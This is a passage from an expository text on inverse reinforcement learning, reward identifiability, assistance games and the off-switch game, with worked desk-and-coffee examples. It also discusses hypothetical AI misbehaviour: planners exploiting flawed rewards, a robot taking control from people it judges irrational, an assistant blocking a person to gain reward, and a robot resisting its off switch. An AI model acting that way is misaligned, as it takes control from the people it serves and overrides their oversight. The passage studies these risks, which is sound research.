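| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The imitations were recognisable in every case, and most of the weights make sense. Collisions have a negative weight for the nice driver, a positive weight for the nasty one, and a weight near zero for the driver who ignored other cars. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, and the algorithm gave the two almost exactly the same weight. Abbeel and Ng promise good performance, but nothing about the weights. This may not matter to someone who only wants a robot that drives well, but it should concern anyone who wants to learn the driver's values from the weights.

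### People who usually choose the better path

Many different mixtures of behaviour can match the same averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed a principle for choosing among them. Their method assigns probabilities to paths so that the average features match the person's. Of all the assignments that do this, it picks the one with the highest *entropy*, which spreads probability most evenly. This avoids assuming anything about the person that the recordings don't support.

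When actions have predictable results, the answer has a simple form. A path's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

P(path) ∝ exp(β · R(path))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the computer divides by the total over all paths to make the probabilities add up to one. This formula is the *noisily rational model* of human choice, in which people take better paths more often but sometimes take worse ones. The number β sets how reliably they choose. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best one. In the maximum-entropy version β is 1, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the weights. When chance affects what happens, as on a slippery table, Gammelli and colleagues also multiply by the probability of each outcome.

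The computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. To improve a guess, it subtracts the feature totals predicted by the current weights from the recorded totals. If people spend an average of 0.1 seconds over laptops and the model predicts 1.5, the difference is negative, so the laptop weight goes down. The weights stop changing when the predicted and recorded totals agree, so this method also matches features.

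Allowing for noise matters with real people. If the robot assumed that the woman always takes the best path, a single careless path over the laptop would rule out a laptop weight that explained all her detours. Under the noisy model, that path is unlikely but possible, so the robot adjusts its estimate of the weight only slightly.

The model also works on behaviour much messier than movement in a simulated grid. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. They used these preferences to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed trip.

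### One trip, two explanations

Suppose the woman carries her own cup across a desk while the robot watches. She can take a short path, which takes 4 seconds and passes the laptop, or a long path, which takes 6 seconds and stays clear of it. The reward of a path is minus the number of seconds it takes, minus a penalty w if it passes the laptop. The robot starts by assigning probability 1/2 each to w = 0, meaning she doesn't care about the laptop, and w = 4, meaning she cares quite a lot. Let β = 1.

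| | Reward of short path | Reward of long path | Probability of long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | −4 | −6 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.12 |
| w = 4 | −8 | −6 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88 |

She takes the long path. By Bayes' rule, the probability that w = 4 becomes

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

If she takes the long path again the next day, it rises to

(0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.98

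One short trip on the third day would bring it back down to 0.88.

This is *Bayesian IRL* with two candidate reward functions. In general, the robot begins with a probability for every set of weights it considers, then multiplies each by the probability of the observed paths under those weights:

P(θ | paths) ∝ P(θ) · P(path₁ | θ) · P(path₂ | θ) · …

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) normally produces one best set of reward weights. Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidate sets and measures how much they still differ, so the robot can detect when it has too little information to act alone.

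The robot uses these probabilities to choose its own path. Before it has watched her, the average penalty is 2, so it rates both paths at −6. After it sees her take the long path once, the average penalty rises to about 3.5, so it rates the short path at −7.5 and takes the long one.

The result also applies when the desk changes. If a chair lengthens the detour to 9 seconds, the robot passes the laptop, because that path scores −7.5 and the detour scores −9. If someone puts the laptop away, the robot takes the 4-second path. A clone that had seen only the original desk would have no basis for either decision and might keep detouring around an empty spot.

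But the robot's inference depends on its assumptions. With β = 0.25, the robot assumes the woman chooses erratically, and one long trip raises the probability of w = 4 only to 0.62. With β = 3, the same trip raises it to 0.998. The inference also depends on which penalties the robot considers. If her true penalty were 10, she would accept the 9-second detour but the robot would not, and watching her take the 6-second path another hundred times would only make it more certain of the wrong penalty.

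A real arm can also take far more than two paths. With five possible moves at each of 60 steps, there are 5⁶⁰, or nearly 10⁴², paths, and the formula requires a total over all of them. If the robot's world can be represented with a manageable number of states, the robot can compute this total step by step without listing the paths. Otherwise it has to approximate the total, for example by sampling some of the paths.

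### What each method needs

Cloning is the least demanding method because it requires no list of features, model of the world or planning during training. An engineer can therefore add more recordings and a bigger network without changing the method. Recent general-purpose robot models use this approach. Gammelli and colleagues describe *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and spoken or written instructions and produce robot actions. Developers typically train them first on large collections of images and text, then on robot data. The second stage is usually behaviour cloning on a very large scale.

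Larger datasets help with some of ALVINN's problems. They contain more odd situations and recoveries, and a model trained on millions of pictures of laptops will probably recognise an unfamiliar one. But errors can still grow in a policy of any size if its mistakes can take it into situations its data doesn't cover. Despite all its human video, the ETH system failed more often than it succeeded until it trained on corrections to its own failed attempts. So in 2026 the system still relied heavily on the remedy behind DAgger, although a machine had replaced the expert who supplied the corrections.

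A clone also copies people's faults, and methods that avoid this tend to reintroduce rewards. Gammelli and colleagues describe several ways to learn from imperfect recordings, such as keeping only the best ones or giving better actions more weight in training. Someone first has to decide which recordings are better, and if the score is delivery time, the filter will keep the recordings of people who rushed past the laptop.

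IRL lets a robot apply what it has learned to situations that no demonstration covered. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. An IRL robot can learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and look for such roads anywhere. The learned reward can also work for a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's. A gripper that can't turn the way a wrist does can plan its own route around the laptop, because it has learned how strongly to avoid going near one.

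An explicit reward is also easier to examine. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that behaviour learned by imitation often can't be explained in terms of the principles behind it. If the reward is a list of weights, a person can at least see if collisions count for almost nothing.

These benefits depend on the features. Abbeel and Ng showed that when the true reward includes something the features don't capture, the robot's possible loss grows with the size of the missing part. The possible loss is small if the missing part is a slight preference for one side of the desk, but much larger if it is the cat's safety. A planner can also do more harm with a faulty reward than a clone does with a faulty prediction. Until it drifts, a clone stays close to what people did, while a planner will exploit any gap in the reward, such as a missing term for the cup's height. Gammelli and colleagues similarly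 warn that a planner using a learned model of the world will favor plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

IRL has also been harder to scale up. Abbeel and Ng had to reduce their small highway simulator to a limited set of states to solve the planning problem in each of 30 rounds. The 2026 tests by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who infer separate weights for several values, still use simulated worlds with discrete states: a firefighting scenario and a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The values in the road network are correlated, which makes them hard to separate. If the quickest roads were also the most comfortable, for example, it would be hard to tell from a driver's route whether the driver valued speed or comfort.

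A robot can combine the methods by using a cloned policy to generate possible actions and a reward function to choose between them. The ETH system already does something similar when it generates corrections, but it scores the alternatives by progress towards success. If it instead scored them with a reward inferred from people's detours, it could reject a fast, successful delivery that took the cup over the laptop. It would first need to predict the positions of the laptop, the cup and the person accurately enough to measure the distances between them.

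## What behaviour cannot tell the robot

Suppose the woman with the coffee always takes the path that is best by her own standards, and the robot can observe everything she does for an unlimited time. The robot still can't work out her reward function, because many different reward functions would lead her to do the same things. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of some kind would single it out, and watching one person at one desk rarely does.

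The problem is older than robot learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could work out a control system's objective by watching it run optimally. A robot watching real people must also decide which of their actions were mistakes.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The best-known example is the all-zero reward, which makes every path equally good. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this example has given people the wrong impression that no reward can ever be identified. Under the noisily rational model, someone who cared about nothing would take the short path and the long path equally often. If the person being watched takes the long one nine times in ten, the robot can rule out the all-zero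 reward.

Rescaling is harder to rule out but mostly harmless. A robot that penalises each second by 1 and each laptop crossing by 10 picks the same paths as one that penalises them by 2 and 20. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists constant rewards and rescaling as two sources of ambiguity, and adds that the observed behaviour may be too limited to distinguish two rewards that both explain it.

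A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ again makes later moments count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this never changes which policy is best. They also proved that rescaling and shaping are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

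A simple example shows why it works. A cup on a desk can be at the start, over the laptop, or delivered. The woman can move it straight across in two moves of two seconds each, or round the laptop in one move of six seconds. The reward falls by 1 for each second and by 4 for putting the cup over the laptop, and rises by 10 on delivery. The potential is 12 for "over the laptop" and 0 for the other two states, with γ = 1 to keep the sums easy.

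| Move | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → over the laptop | −6 | +12 | +6 |
| Over the laptop → delivered | +8 | −12 | −4 |
| Start → delivered, going round | +4 | 0 | +4 |

Carrying the coffee over the laptop earns 2 in total under both rewards, and going round earns 4. Shaping adds 12 points when the coffee moves over the laptop and subtracts them when it moves away, so she goes round in both cases. But anyone reading the shaped rewards would conclude that she loves having coffee above her laptop and hates taking it away.

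A robot can use either reward if it plans the whole trip. If it looks only one move ahead, the shaped reward sends it over the laptop, because that first move earns 6 and the detour earns 4. The two rewards also stop being interchangeable if the task can end early, with the cup still over the keyboard.

### When the ambiguity does damage

A robot doesn't need to know the true reward function if every candidate would lead it to do the same thing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. It shows which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data exactly the same, and which would leave the result of each use of the reward the same. The data is good enough for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

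By this test, most kinds of data are good enough if the robot will work in the same environment it learned in and can find the best policy there. The same data may be inadequate if the environment changes.

Suppose the woman sets her cup on a wet saucer, where it tips over one time in ten. She values a spill at −100 and a safe landing at 0, so using the saucer is worth −10 to her on average. A robot could explain her behaviour equally well by assuming she values using the saucer at −10, whatever happens to the cup. It could also assume she values a safe landing at 10 and a spill at −190, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190 is also −10.

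Now suppose someone dries the saucer, so the cup tips only one time in a hundred. Using the saucer is worth −1 under the true reward, −10 under the first alternative and +8 under the second. A robot with the second alternative would put the cup down more often than it needed to. Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Wherever the chances of the outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any value you choose, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives an action that value in the new environment.

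This result holds only if the reward can vary with how an action turns out. If the reward can depend only on the present state and the action, as Cao and colleagues assume, the saucer problem disappears, though shaping can still mislead. The choice between these assumptions determines whether a robot trained in a simulator with slightly wrong physics has any guarantee in a real kitchen.

The kind of data matters too. Each row of this table assumes unlimited data from a single environment.

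| What the robot observes | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a noisily rational person takes each action | Shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward the same |
| How often such a person prefers one stretch of movement to another, for all possible pairs | Only changes to moves that can't happen |

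Skalse and colleagues point out that the result in the last row depends on seeing each pair of movements compared many times, on including some very odd comparisons (a single move against no movement at all, for instance), and on people's errors following the assumed formula exactly. The result is therefore a weaker argument for asking people to compare movements than it appears.

### Watching the same person somewhere else

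Cao and colleagues found every reward that fits the behaviour of a noisily rational person in one environment. Pick any function v that says how good it is to be in each state. There is then exactly one reward that produces both the observed behaviour π and those values:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T gives the chance that an action leads to each next state, the sum is over those states, and λ is 1/β, so a larger λ means a less reliable person. Since v can be anything, there are infinitely many answers.

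With ten positions for the cup and four possible moves at each, the reward contains 40 numbers. The robot can observe how often the woman makes each move, but the four frequencies at a position must add up to one, so it gets only 30 independent numbers. Ten numbers, one for each position, remain undetermined because her behaviour depends on both what she enjoys now and what she expects later. She may carry the cup along the back of the desk because she likes it there, or because that route leads somewhere she likes.

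A second environment can separate the two. If a chair blocks the back of the desk, the same position leads somewhere else, and her behaviour changes only if the destination attracted her. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments, or at two levels of patience, can determine the reward except for an added constant, which doesn't affect choices. The reward has to stay the same, and the environments have to differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the failures in terms of shaping. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second produces the same new reward, the robot can't tell the original from the shaped version.

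These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Two nearly identical desks may meet them mathematically, but small errors in estimating her behaviour can then become large errors in the reward the robot infers. It's also difficult to change someone's patience without changing what she wants. If the woman is late for a meeting, she may care more about saving time that day, and a robot that assumes only her environment has changed will combine two different rewards.

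A robot can find the only reward that fits people's behaviour and still be wrong about what they value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied a learner that has to guess how much two experts discount future rewards. In a toy environment, every pair of guesses gave exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. Because every pair of guesses led to a single reward that fit perfectly, an engineer could not use that result to tell whether the guesses were right.

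Kim and colleagues asked which environments are good for inferring rewards. They considered noisily rational people who start from a known state, act for a known number of steps, and take actions with predictable results. Under these conditions, a person's behaviour always reveals how they rank whole paths, but it reveals the reward of each separate move only if the environment isn't *periodic*.

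For example, if a desk has two sides and every move takes the cup to the other side, every round trip has an even number of moves. The robot could then raise the reward on the left and lower it on the right by the same amount, and the changes would add up to the same total over any trip of a given length. If the woman can also hold the cup still for a moment, round trips can have odd lengths too, and this pattern no longer holds. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues say that a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze with cheese, traps and the scent of females should let the mice stay put.

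They also warn that a robot can't learn what people value from their behaviour when those people have no real control over what happens. For example, it can't learn a passenger's preferred route from where the plane goes. If the next state is random whatever a noisily rational person does, she acts at random too, even if she values one state far more than the others.

### Values and mistakes

In all these results, the person either is perfect or makes random mistakes of a kind the robot knows in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour:

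p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The robot can observe π but has to infer both p and R, and here are four ways to explain why the woman carries her coffee round the laptop:

- She wants to protect the laptop, and she plans well.
- She wants coffee on the laptop, and she always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and her planner would produce the detour whatever she wanted.
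- She values making exactly the movements she makes, and always does whatever is most rewarding at that moment.

In the earlier two-path example, with β = 1, a woman who cared about the laptop (a penalty w of 4 for passing it) took the long path 88% of the time. A woman with β = −1 tends to choose the worse path, so if she doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0), she also takes the long path 88% of the time, because it is slower. If the robot starts out considering both values of β equally likely, its probability that she cares stays at 50%, however many detours it watches.

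Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because the competing explanations cover everything she would do in every situation and so predict the same behaviour at the next desk. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem by Everitt and others to show how badly the robot could do. If it assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could suffer.

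Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program for "she wants nothing and simply does this" needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce anyway. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. So a robot can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

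The sensible explanation probably isn't the simplest either, because it has to state how large each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A good account of human planning would need to include this difference. Adding running time to the measure of simplicity doesn't help, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward alone.

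Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any, in any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when the questions are reworded or reordered. But the sign-flipping result doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity isn't a complete solution.

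A poker hand illustrates how the same action can serve opposite desires. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he has both of the remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. A friend would try to work out which she wanted by watching her play other hands, but would already be assuming a lot about how people think. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell from her code whether she calculated odds or studied Bob's behaviour. To do the same with a brain, we would need to know what its activity represents.

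### What breaks the tie

People make these judgements all the time and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply. They call these assumptions *normative* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. So a robot needs such assumptions too, and an engineer has to choose them.

The most basic assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the two-path example, this rules out β = −1, so the robot can learn from the detours again. The assumption is reasonable for an adult carrying a cup across her own desk, and I would want any robot to have it.

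 It's less safe for a beginner in an unfamiliar task, or for the three-year-olds in the test with the two trays of treats.

Most methods also assume that people's mistakes are random and average out over many observations. This is much harder to defend, because people are overconfident, underestimate how long their work will take and put off unpleasant jobs. Since these errors push in the same direction every time, more data makes the robot more confident in a wrong answer about what people value.

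An engineer could instead try to learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. The engineer could also watch people in tasks where their goals are known, learn what mistakes they make, and apply this to other tasks. But someone has to specify the goals in the first set of tasks, and people have to make similar mistakes in the second. The second condition could fail, for example, if a pupil rushes through sums but not through drawings.

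### Errors that look like values

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways a wrong model of a person leads to wrong conclusions about her values. One is to assume that she knows what the robot knows. If she walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. If she keeps forgetting her password, the same robot might infer that she likes resetting it. The woman with the coffee may pass the laptop because she thinks the lid on her cup is tight.

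A robot can also be wrong about what she is able to do. If she never lifts the cup over a tall stack of books, it may conclude that she cares about the books, when the real reason is a sore shoulder. Some movements may not be choices at all. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex has revealed anything about his values. Software that labels actions in video will class such movements as choices or not, probably without anyone noticing.

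Their most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, finishing brings a reward R, and each day of waiting reduces that reward only slightly. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice cares about finishing but leaves the task until the last possible day.

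*Hyperbolic discounting* can explain this. In its usual form, a cost C that lies d days ahead feels like

C / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. With k = 1, an hour of tedium that feels like 1 today feels like only 0.5 if it happens tomorrow. Waiting until tomorrow therefore looks attractive today, and it looks just as attractive again tomorrow.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference programs on Alice's choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finished on the last day, its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second program also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

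The first program's mistake would matter to a robot assistant. On day six it might helpfully take the paper off her calendar.

Long plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A robot that believes she enjoys boring jobs will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A robot that understands her plan could get every day right, but if small errors about the details make it mispredict a few days, it will do worse than the first robot. Choosing the model that best predicts her behaviour can therefore mean inferring the wrong values.

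The available recordings often make this worse because they cover a few minutes of each person's life instead of following one person for months. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that sample different voters each time. If a candidate gains two points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Similarly, a hundred short clips of student nurses practising injections on oranges don't show whether any of the students went on to treat patients, which was the purpose of the practice.

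### One careless trip

Inattention is probably the most common of these errors at a desk. In the two-path example, with β = 1 and the robot undecided between w = 0 and w = 4, suppose the woman's phone rings and she carries the cup straight past the laptop while looking at her phone. By the same calculation as for her detours, the robot would be 88% sure after this one trip that she doesn't mind about the laptop, and 98% sure after a second.

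The noisily rational model treats each mistake as an independent slip that becomes rarer as the stakes rise. But a phone call can make her ignore the laptop completely, however much she cares about it.

Suppose the robot allows a 50% chance that she isn't thinking about the laptop on a given trip, in which case she acts as if w were 0. The robot then expects a woman who cares about the laptop to take the short path half the time (12% of the time when she is thinking about it and 88% when she isn't). Seeing her take that path once leaves the robot only 64% sure that she doesn't mind. Seeing it a second time raises that to 76%, if her attention on the second trip is independent of her attention on the first.

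But if something like a deadline distracts her for the whole period, the trips no longer count as separate evidence. If there is a 50% chance of this, the robot can never be more than 67% sure that she doesn't mind, even after a thousand short trips.

### Attention to one thing at a time

People are rarely careless about everything at once. Merker and colleagues represent this by replacing the single β with a separate one for each feature:

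P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₖθₖφₖ)

Here φᵢ is the path's total for feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably her movements reflect how much she cares. She might have a high β for the cup's angle and a β near zero for the laptop.

When the laptop's β is zero, its term disappears from the formula, and the recordings look the same whether her laptop weight is 0 or −100. The robot then can't tell inattention from indifference. The ambiguity remains when β is above zero, because β and θ appear only as a product. A weight of −8 with a β of 0.5 predicts exactly the same paths as a weight of −4 with a β of 1. To infer from the cup's path how much she cares about the laptop, the robot must already know how carefully she was attending to it.

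The recordings can show where the problem is likely to be. Features that someone controls carefully tend to vary little from one demonstration to the next, while neglected ones tend to vary a lot. Merker and colleagues simulated the variation in each case to give the robot something to compare the recordings with. But the comparison can't show whether the person neglected a feature or is indifferent to it, so their robot then asks the person.

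The model also simplifies attention by treating it as fixed for a whole session, although a person's attention can drift within a single trip. And neglecting a feature doesn't always produce bad movements. In the simulated tests, demonstrators who ignored the cup's height above the table sometimes did well on it anyway because they attended to the other features.

### How accurate the model of a person has to be

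Some errors in the robot's model of a person do little harm. Suppose the woman's true penalty for passing the laptop is 4 and her true β is 1. Over many trips, the robot sees her take the 2-second detour 88% of the time. The penalty that best fits this record is 6 if the robot wrongly assumes a β of 0.5, and 3 if it assumes a β of 2. A robot using either estimate will still make the right choice whenever the detour adds less than three seconds or more than six. Between three and six seconds, it may detour when she wouldn't, or pass the laptop when she'd go round.

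Mistakes can help the robot if it knows what kind they are. If the laptop were on a second desk, where the detour adds 3 seconds instead of 2, a perfectly reliable woman would still take the detour every time. From her choices at both desks, the robot would learn only that her penalty is at least 3. The noisily rational woman takes the detour 88% of the time at the first desk and 73% at the second. Under the model, the robot can work out both her β (1) and her penalty (4) from these two figures, because how often she takes the short route shows how close the decision was. Skalse and colleagues found the same effect in comparisons. With unlimited data, noisy judgements show how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better, while perfect judgements show only the latter.

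The benefit disappears if the mistakes have another cause. Suppose the woman cares a lot about the laptop but always takes the short path when her phone rings, which happens on 12% of trips. She then takes the detour 88% of the time at both desks. A robot that had seen only the first desk would infer a penalty of 4 and have no reason to doubt it. If it also saw the second, it could notice that the extra second of walking made no difference, so its model of her must be wrong. This is a practical reason to record people in varied conditions, even though, by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, no amount of variety can test every assumption.

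A robot can also go wrong by treating too much of what people do as a mistake. If it decides that the woman's detours are a bad habit, it will take the coffee straight past the laptop and count this as help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot serving people's inferred preferences as well as possible would have a reason to take control away from anyone it judged irrational.

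## Asking, being corrected and being switched off

So far the woman has carried her coffee as if the robot weren't in the room, but she knows it is there. She can slow down beside the laptop so that the robot notices, tell it to be careful, grab its arm or press its off switch. The robot can also ask her what she wants, and one answer can settle something it couldn't learn from watching her make a thousand trips. But a robot that is sure it already knows what she wants has little reason to ask, or to stop when she tells it to.

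### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes two criticisms of ordinary IRL. A robot that watched people in the morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that people act efficiently, as though they were alone, but acting that way is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a cup of coffee quickly doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

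They proposed a game with two players, a person and a robot. At each step both see the state s, both choose an action, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ describes what the person values. Only the person knows θ. As in Bayesian IRL, the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as she acts. Researchers call this setup an *assistance game*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

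Nobody has to program the robot to ask questions, because it does better by asking whenever the answer is worth more than the time the question takes. In the earlier desk example, the path past the laptop takes 4 seconds and the path around it takes 6. If the robot considers laptop penalties of 0 and 4 equally likely, its expected score without asking is −6 on either path. If it knew the answer, it would take the short path half the time, scoring −4, and the long path the other half, scoring −6, for an average of −5. A question is therefore worth asking if it burdens her less than a one-second delay would. Once the robot has seen her take the long path and is 88% sure that she cares about the laptop, a question is worth only about a quarter of a second, and the robot should probably keep quiet.

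### Demonstrations meant as lessons

The person has the same reason to teach as the robot has to ask. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot starts out thinking every value of θ is equally likely. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

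Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, but a robot that interprets this as near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

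One paperclip and one staple, followed by 50 of each, are worth 51 whatever θ is. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

They also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid whose squares had different rewards. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstrator visited the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robots that had watched instructive demonstrations did better when they later acted alone.

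The robot has to recognise when a person is teaching it. If the woman swings her cup a metre wide of the laptop to make a point, a robot that doesn't realise she is exaggerating will overestimate how much she cares about keeping the two apart, and may copy the detour. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) addresses this with models from cognitive science. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly for what they will teach, and a *pragmatic* robot interprets those actions on that assumption.

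This works only if the two expectations match. A robot that expects a lesson may read too much into the path of someone who was in a hurry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best that a person and a robot can do if they agree on their strategies in advance, but left open how two strangers would come to agree. Their result also predicts that experienced users will stop giving the efficient demonstrations that ordinary IRL assumes.

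### From toy games to Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot must plan for every θ it considers possible and for how the person might respond. For years researchers mostly tried them in small grid worlds with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and the assistant has to help without seeing the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward they share, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

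With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts the person's next move. The program then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does, and uses these predictions to estimate how each would turn out.

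To help the standard method, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Models that assumed near-perfect play built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Models trained to imitate five people, using 18 recorded sessions, predicted actions well but built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning came closest to real people overall. With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about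 3%.

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it took corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

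This is a big increase in size, but the values are still simple. Each house has one correct blueprint, which the participant can see throughout, and a wrong block is equally bad wherever it is. The woman with the coffee has no such blueprint, and some of her robot's mistakes would be much worse than others.

### The off-switch game

Suppose the robot has worked out a plan and the woman reaches for its off switch. Russell observed that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot with a fixed objective has a reason to stop her even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave the switch alone.

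The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what its plan is worth to her. It moves first and has three options. It can carry out the plan without asking her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Say the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −15 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 on average. If the robot waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, waiting is worth

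0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 = 3.6

which is still better than acting.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a faultless person | Wait for a person who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −10 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.75 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.45 |

With a person who never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any beliefs the robot might have about the plan's value. If she presses the switch, the robot can infer that the plan was bad for her, so it has reason to stop.

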